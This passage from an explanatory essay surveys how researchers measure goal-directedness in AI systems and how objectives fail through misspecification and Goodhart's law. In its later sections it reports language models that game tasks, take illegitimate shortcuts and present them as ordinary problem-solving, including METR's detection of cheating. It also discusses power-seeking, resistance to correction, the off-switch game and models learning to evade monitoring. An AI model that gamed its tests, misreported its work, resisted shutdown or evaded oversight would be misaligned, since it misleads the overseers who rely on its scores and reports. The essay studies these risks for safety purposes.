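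Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and the score is always 0 for a utility that the system's actions cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of choices, because a longer record can contain more evidence. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices could score up to 6.9, so comparing raw scores from short and long tasks would be misleading.

If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search through a family of utility functions and report the highest score, which depends heavily on the family they choose. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score. This is the old problem that any behaviour fits some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting utility depend only on other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They don't expect to learn much by measuring a language model's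 goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because writing that text is the model's own action.

They tried the method on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get past a cliff to a goal region while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They worked out the best policy for goal regions of different sizes and scored each policy twice.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the real reward | Best score the search found |
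|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a large goal region is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, so the scores for the real reward are lower when the region is bigger. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the agent always goes to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. In the top row, the search did worse than the real reward because it can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound. Even when a policy maximises its reward perfectly, a different objective may best predict its behaviour.

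The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. If a mouse eats only to stop being hungry, and eating is the only way it can affect its hunger, it will score at least as high for eating as for being full. They find this somewhat reassuring, because an agent with plans for next week must also show signs of goal-directedness tomorrow.

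A bigger limitation is that the score covers only the situations the system meets. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would have predicted the agent's behaviour equally well. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing systems under deliberate changes to their surroundings, and think that methods that examine a network's internals might eventually do better.

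### How much of its ability does a system use?

Suppose a mouse has a poor nose that misleads it one time in five, and it always goes where it smells cheese. It reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time and scores only 0.19, although it could hardly try harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system with the best it could do given its abilities:

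goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random actions)

The mouse now scores 1, because with that nose it could not do any better.

Finding out what a model's abilities allow it to achieve is difficult. Everitt and colleagues use toy-block tasks that break down into smaller tasks, and test the smaller tasks separately. In one, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first recorded each model's errors when its only job was to estimate the height of one block. Then they simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors from that record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those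 towers is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when estimating a single block.

In an invented example with five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of about 17.5 cm. A model that measures well enough to average 17.2 cm, but actually averages 16.65 cm, scores 1.65/2.2, or 0.75. A second model that measures too badly to average more than 16.4 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter than the first model's.

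The goal in three further tasks was to arrive at two towers of nearly equal height. In the easiest, the model knew the heights and only had to name an arrangement. In the next, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as a distraction. The hardest kept all of this and also required the model to measure the heights. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

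Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model were excellent at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they got lower scores.

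The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a collapsed tower, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement was far from enough to bring it up to its full ability.

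The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain why the Gemini models did worse when they had to organise the whole task themselves. They generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the small tasks one at a time in a single long conversation. Another possible explanation is that knowing when to apply a skill is itself an ability, which the separate tests don't measure. The researchers reply that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the task, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

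The score also measures only how well a system pursues the assigned goal, so a system that pursues a different goal very effectively could score low. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. All eight models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

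### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, whose parameters OpenAI has published, a grid map with text symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and the goal. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

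The model always saw the whole map, because earlier trials with parts of it hidden had gone badly. In those trials, even GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Such failures make it hard to tell whether a system lacks the goal or the skill to pursue it.

On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves were correct in full mazes. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance (p-values for success rate and accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.95). An agent with a fixed habit of going right, like the CoinRun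 agent, would have failed this test.

The researchers next tested the model on grids with keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. In a third set of grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

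This resembles the game agent that kept collecting keys it did not need, but that agent had learned in a game where collecting keys was useful. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained keys and doors at length and stressed that the model must get the key before it can open a door. Either way, something besides the assigned goal affected the model's route.

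The researchers tested what the model represented by training probes on its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes the map. Each probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the model itself. A probe made from a small neural network was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on 11 by 11 grids. It recognised the goal's true square in 83–99% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids. It identified walls much less reliably. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39% of the time on the 11 by 11 grids, so the information is present but hard to extract, and the neural network probe may be computing part of the answer itself.

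Mistakes can also be judged against the model's own blurred map of the grid. If the model places the goal one square too far left, a step to the left can be wrong on the real grid but sensible on the model's map. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the decoded maps and found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on those maps. They conclude that many of its failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

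That conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. With only four possible moves, a move that is wrong on the real grid will sometimes be right on an inaccurate decoded map by chance. The real grid also explains the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps do (87% against 83%, averaged over the grid sizes). The decoded maps do better if one allows several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes more moves count as right.

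The researchers used other probes to predict the model's next ten moves. These probes got the next move right 42% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their accuracy in predicting all of the next five moves was highest before the reasoning, at 7%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The map of the grid was also harder to recover after the reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid to choosing its next step.

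The weakest part of the evidence is the link from these representations to behaviour. The researchers ran the model on a grid and on a copy with the goal or the model moved, then transferred activations from one run to the other. Transferring a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Transferring every layer at once always changed it, but doing so at the part of the text that holds the map is nearly the same as showing the model the other map. In the chess and Sokoban networks, narrower changes were enough to alter the play. So the probes show that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain information about where the goal is, but nobody has yet identified the part of the network that uses it to choose a move.

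### Choices, errors and rewards

A further approach asks a model to choose between outcomes and fits a utility to its answers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply the idea to language models. In a simple version, researchers repeatedly ask which of two things a town should build and assume that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Suppose a model chooses a library over a swimming pool 73% of the time, and a pool over a car park 73% of the time. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit both results, and they predict that it will choose the library over the car park 88% of the time. If it does, the three utilities describe its choices. If it chooses the library only half the time, no three utilities will fit all the results. The test can therefore fail, whereas a search through utility functions over entire histories will always find one that fits.

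A model that always picks whichever option comes first will seem to have strong preferences unless researchers alternate the order, in which case it will look indifferent. A model's answers may also poorly predict what it does when it has a budget to spend. Even if an objective fits the answers perfectly, the model may not compute it.

Errors are another source of evidence. Hägele and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. For numerical answers, statisticians have long done this with the identity

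average squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + variance of the answers

Suppose the right answer is 10. One system answers 7 every time, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first system's error is entirely consistent and the second's is entirely inconsistent. This matters for goals because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should repeatedly go wrong in the same direction, as the delivery robot does whenever the only mat lies by the bins.

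The inference doesn't work as well in reverse. The program that returns 1.6x has no goal, yet it makes the same error whenever it receives the same x. A chess player who badly wants to win may blunder differently in every game. GPT-OSS-20B's moves became more variable on harder grids, although its instructions were the same. So inconsistent errors are not a reason to rule out goals, though consistent ones are a reason to look for a wrong goal.

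Another approach is to study the reward. Developers often train chat models with a reward model and may not know which qualities it scores highly. The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* breaks the reward model's scores down into a few plain-English objectives, such as being concise. It finds the answers whose scores the current list of objectives explains worst and has a language model propose what they have in common. It then adds the proposal that most reduces the unexplained part of the scores, provided that proposal is understandable and follows a clear trend according to the method's tests. It repeats these steps until the list is as long as the user wants.

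According to the paper, this captures more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In a case study on safety training, it also showed that the reward favoured a more permissive attitude to discussing illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. This helps a developer who wants to correct the reward, but the method describes only the training objective. The CoinRun agent's reward was already clear, and knowing it did not reveal that the agent had learned to go right.

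### Can the measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of this can amount to an objective measurement. In their view, a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system itself. They begin with three variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering about.
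- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It cannot move, so its "behaviour" is both random and the best possible.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so one cannot tell whether it is collecting black holes.

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives a score of 0 in each of these cases, because actions make no difference to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they doubt that it covers the black hole, where the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. The score is still 0 there. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy with that utility is to move at random, so supposing that the mouse wants the black hole does not improve the prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help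 with such cases. For the stone, though, the corrected formula comes to 0 divided by 0, so the score is undefined, which seems appropriate.

The missing cheese is a more serious case. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then both the highest and the lowest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is a technicality, since 0 still means that the goal does not help predict the behaviour. But a hungry mouse in an empty grid may well be looking for cheese, just as Okasha's salmon heads for a stream that has dried up, and the measure will not detect this. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that the score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can get more evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

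Their strongest objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and want it now or be content to wait. Perhaps it wants only the protein, or just to stop feeling hungry. One can always add another condition to the description, and the mouse's behaviour so far will not distinguish between most pairs of descriptions. The same difficulty arises in practice when a language model seems to be trying to keep people out of its server, because somebody has to decide exactly what would count as wanting that.

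Experiments can settle some of these questions. Researchers can offer a different cheese, delay it, or feed the mouse first, as Dickinson did with his rats. The cliff experiment quantified the problem. With a goal region of four squares, a narrower description of the goal scored about 35 and the real one about 19. But further experiments are always possible, and the score depends on which descriptions the researchers thought of trying and how finely they divided the outcomes.

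Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about finding goals by inspecting a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the networks' parameters to another program, which could not identify the task a network had learned any better than by chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and that different networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. They acknowledge that the fault may lie with their probes. Their networks also differ greatly from the systems that matter here, because a network that sorts points into two groups has a training objective but no evident need to represent a goal. Arghal and colleagues probed activations instead of parameters and could determine the goal's location in the grid fairly well.

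Another objection is that an agent's goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may learn to search for something yellow and always find cheese, even though nothing inside it represents cheese. It helps to distinguish the mouse's represented objective, which is something yellow, from the objective an observer fits to its behaviour, which may be cheese if the observer has only seen it with cheese. An experimenter can test which objective predicts the mouse's next move by offering it something yellow that isn't cheese, such as a lemon.

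Other agents also make goal-directedness harder to measure. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Researchers can treat the second mouse as part of the environment, but this works only while its habits stay the same. This is a good objection to applying the measure to real markets or crowded networks, but a weaker reason to doubt that goal-directedness exists, since many well-defined quantities are too hard to compute.

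Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the researcher's choices, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train and relative to the ground, and people who agree on which they mean will get the same answer. Likewise, once researchers have settled on the cheese, the two directions and the mouse's record, they will all get a score of 0.37. The comparison with speed is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, while nobody has a rule for converting a score for "cheese" into a score for "not being hungry".

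Rajcic and Søgaard do not want researchers to abandon these measures, and are open to treating them as useful tools whose assumptions researchers should state. For safety, they would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They concede that people keep finding new uses for AI, so a simulation may not resemble the situations that matter later. Whoever runs the simulation also has to decide which behaviour to record and what would count as a warning sign, and will face many of the same choices about description.

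## What choosing the objective does and does not control

The third claim of the objective-function picture, that whoever sets the objective controls the system, is partly true. A new objective can change nearly everything a system does, but having a large effect on something is different from controlling it. Someone who cuts a car's brake cable has a large effect on where the car goes, but doesn't control it as a driver does, because they can't make it go where they want.

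### Health measured by cost

American hospitals use software to identify patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients, along with its inputs, its objective and the patients' health records. The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, which was easier to measure.

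The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent on average $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, for reasons that probably include poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were, even though race was not among the inputs. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

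Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the same data with the same method, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that would flare up. This is strong evidence that the choice of objective matters. It also shows that developers can influence an outcome without controlling it. The original developers had left race out of the inputs, so they presumably wanted equal treatment, but they didn't get it even though their algorithm predicted cost well.

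### Goodhart's law

Using the cost of care to measure the need for it is a misspecification that exists before any training. Other misspecifications are harmless until somebody optimises the objective hard, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose an engineer generates candidate programs, tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score. For nearly every candidate, the score equals the program's real quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. But one candidate in a thousand is worthless and scores 100 because of a fault in the test.

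| Candidates tried | Average quality of the one she keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 |
| 31 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

A longer search helps at first, but eventually it almost always finds a program that benefits from the fault. The winning score keeps rising throughout the table. She would do best to stop at 31, but she can only work that out if she knows how common the worthless high scorers are. If they were one in 100,000, she should continue to about 316. If the test were never wrong by more than half a point, she could search for as long as she liked without ending up with a program more than one point worse than the best she had tried.

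The best-known early case in AI is from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting rewards and never finished the race. The score had been a reasonable measure of progress for people trying to win.

### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can optimise a stand-in, or proxy, with no risk of making things worse. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for the proxy reward it earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

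J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms. It then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy instead assigns 1 to both the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, any set of rooms it ranks above another is at least as good for the owner.

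Overlooking differences in value can also be harmless. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives each room a value of 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is no longer safe, because the kitchen is now worth more to the owner than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still ranks those two rooms higher.

This assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes unsafe. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The attic robot scores 1 a day on the proxy and the other scores 0.9, but their daily values to the owner are 1 and 1.9.

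Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite environments with Markov rewards, if every policy that involves chance is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, so a policy that involves chance can give up a very small amount of something the proxy counts in return for a lot of something it ignores. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of chance. But for any finite list of policies, some informative proxy that differs from the true reward is unhackable.

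Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if training would never find the policy that the proxy undervalues. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A robot that has fully optimised the proxy for the attic and the bedroom will clean both every day, which is no disaster, since it is worth at least 2 to the owner. The theorem shows that an imperfect reward almost never comes with a guarantee, but only experiments can show how often optimising such a reward goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, researchers deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

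### Reward hacking by recent language models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something that nobody wants. In one, the model records sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, it should send every customer it serves a link for rating the service, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for angry customers. Every leading model they tested, all from 2025, gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 gamed them most often and Anthropic's Claude models least.

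They also tested four open models before and after further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Gaming increased in all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the earlier versions sometimes got stuck before they could cheat. Letting a model give up on a task, or telling it not to exploit a particular feature, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

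In those tasks an honest model often could not get the high score, but Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly. The models took illegitimate shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The two differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman also gave each model only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so smaller differences between models may mean little. In 72% of the cases, the model gave an explicit reason for the shortcut, and models often presented it as ordinary problem-solving.

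Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

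| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were long enough to take a person eight hours or more, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long ones. From other evidence, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

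METR wrote the scoring rule and decided what would count as cheating, but the model still reached high scores in ways METR had not allowed. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes them has some influence, though it is hard to know in advance how much.

### From misspecification to a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that misspecification, together with Goodhart's law, gives developers a reason to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

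1. No objective function fully captures what developers want, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and differ between people.
2. Training does not fully achieve even the objective that developers write down.
3. So there is always a gap between score and goal, and under strong optimisation this gap is liable to make the system worse by the standard of the goal.
4. Optimising for general ability and autonomy favours systems that keep themselves running, gather resources and resist correction, because these things help with almost any task.
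5. Developers cannot reliably train this tendency away, because they would have to put the prohibition into an objective, which would also be incomplete and imperfectly learned.
6. Nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, or when a system will become too capable to contain.
7. So developers need a limit, such as stopping training early or restricting what a model is able to represent.

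Objectives are almost certainly incomplete. Maier and colleagues go further and say that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough for a utility function to describe. That is probably true, but it is a problem for the rest of the argument, which treats the true goal as a number that can fall while the score rises.

Whether the gap becomes harmful depends on how large the errors in the score can get. Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who treat the goal and the error as random quantities. Roughly, if extremely good systems are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good system, and optimisation keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score is usually the result of a large error, and optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful without limit. The engineer's worthless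 programs that scored 100 were extreme errors of this kind.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only certain families of distributions. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its objectives leave out so many things that could go wrong. Their argument is a reason to worry, but not an estimate of how common extreme errors are, and developers can repair a faulty test once they find the fault. The mathematics also describes picking the highest scorers from a random collection, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point and may miss extreme cases that an exhaustive search would find.

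Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Maier and colleagues cite a theorem by Alex Turner and others that, in most environments of a certain kind and for most rewards, optimal policies tend to seek power. This is in some tension with their argument that training never produces an optimal policy. A slightly suboptimal system might still seek power, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously established that power-seeking makes slight misspecification catastrophic.

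Some philosophers reject parts of the idea. David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), disputes that the formal results establish it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. But Maier and colleagues' claim is about what training favours, and training could favour systems that protect their goals whether or not rationality requires it.

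Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They say that resources or continued operation may become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. That seems about right. An agent that has a week to finish a job and can reach its own controls has more to gain from staying on than one that answers a single question. Constraints also don't have to be imposed through training. A company can withhold access to its bank account without teaching the model not to use it.

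This conclusion is hard to apply, because if nobody can locate the harmful point in advance, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit lies below it. Stopping at 100 candidates works well for the engineer if one program in a thousand exploits the test, but very badly if one in ten does. When mistakes are reversible, she can check quality separately and stop when it starts to fall. Maier and colleagues' case is therefore strongest where the first serious failure could be irreversible, and they think losing control of a very capable system would be.

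Skalse and colleagues mention a gentler limit called quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the top few per cent instead of taking the highest scorer. If the engineer tries 10,000 candidates and picks one at random from the top 1%, she gets a worthless program about one time in ten and an excellent one otherwise. The average quality is about 9, compared with almost 0 if she takes the top scorer. She still needs worthless high scorers to be much rarer than one in a hundred, but she doesn't need to know exactly how rare they are.

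### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Stuart Russell instead proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others worked out one consequence of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the average value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that its owner can switch it off. If she can always tell whether the action is good, she allows it when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10, so the average value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot whose objective is to maximise value to its owner therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even without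 a separate rule against doing so.

Owners make mistakes, however. If she misjudges good and bad actions alike at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If it became 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only for an owner who was wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain has nothing to gain by waiting for anyone.

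So whether the robot waits depends on whether it stays uncertain when it should. To learn what people want, it needs a theory of how their behaviour reflects their preferences, which its designers have to supply. If the theory is wrong, the robot can become confident and mistaken, and ignore a veto it should have accepted. The calculation also assumes a machine that compares expected values in this way, which a trained network may not do. Asking also takes time, and in this example it is worth asking a reliable owner only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 4.

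The game illustrates a form of control that doesn't require a correct objective. The owner can stop a bad action that she never thought to prohibit, but only if she recognises it as bad. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could consider patients' records before enrolling them, but their judgement corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score would have given 26.9%.

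### Specifications, constraints, data and inspection

Developers of chat assistants also describe what they want in ordinary language. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Such documents can cover considerations that nobody could put into a formula. But a document can shape a model's parameters only if developers turn it into examples or rewards. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against written principles, and these comparisons help to supply the reward. The result depends partly on how that model interprets the principles.

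In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a similar point about written principles, which still need interpretation in context, a way to settle conflicts, and revision when they fail. Zhou et al. accept that a single number works well as an objective if everything that matters can be measured on a common scale, stays the same from case to case, and may legitimately be traded off. Writing code that has to pass good tests comes close to meeting these conditions, but giving medical advice does not.

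A particular concern is trade-offs that should not be allowed. Suppose an assistant's score is its helpfulness, from 0 to 10, minus 5 if it reveals private information. An answer with a helpfulness of 9 that reveals somebody's address scores 4, which is higher than the score of an answer with a helpfulness of 3 that reveals nothing private. A hard constraint would rule out the answer containing the address, however helpful it was. In this simple case, a penalty of more than 10 would have the same effect, so a single score can sometimes replace a hard constraint.

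Constraints are harder to set when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any answer has a tiny chance of revealing something private, so a constraint against all risk would stop the assistant from saying anything. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues want systems to work out which constraints apply in each context, and to treat asking a question, refusing, or referring the matter to a person as possible actions. This would probably help in many cases, but a rule for deciding which constraints apply can itself be badly specified.

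Developers can also keep the same objective and change the situations in which a system learns or works. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels changed what agents learned from the same reward. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, which cut the rate of illegitimate shortcuts by 87.7% without changing the models or making them worse at their tasks. This approach deals only with weaknesses that somebody has anticipated.

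Inspecting the finished system can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias because they had access to the algorithm's objective, its scores and independent health records, which outsiders rarely get. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before anyone uses it.

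But if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes an inspection, passing becomes a target too. METR was reassured that OpenAI extensively monitors its internal use of models, told METR about incidents, and avoids training models on how their written reasoning looks, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It says that testing a model before release cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

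## How specialists and the public describe purpose, control and unintended behaviour

People who build AI systems and people who read about them in the news often describe the same event in different words. A newspaper may report that an AI went rogue when an engineer would say that its reward was misspecified. The wording matters because the two descriptions suggest different things about what the system was pursuing and who should have prevented the result.

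### What a system is for

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. They write that a natural description is that the system "says" she has a low score and another part of it "decides" to refuse her.

When Lucie asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness, the bank describes SmartCredit's training. Its designers had a database of millions of old cases, and they adjusted the network until its scores were close to those human assessors had given. The training objective was therefore agreement with the assessors. Other lenders choose a different objective, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of predicting "creditworthiness" by predicting the probability of a missed loan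 payment. A banker would describe both programs as judging creditworthiness, but the first will reproduce any prejudice the assessors had, while the second depends on whether past borrowers missed payments.

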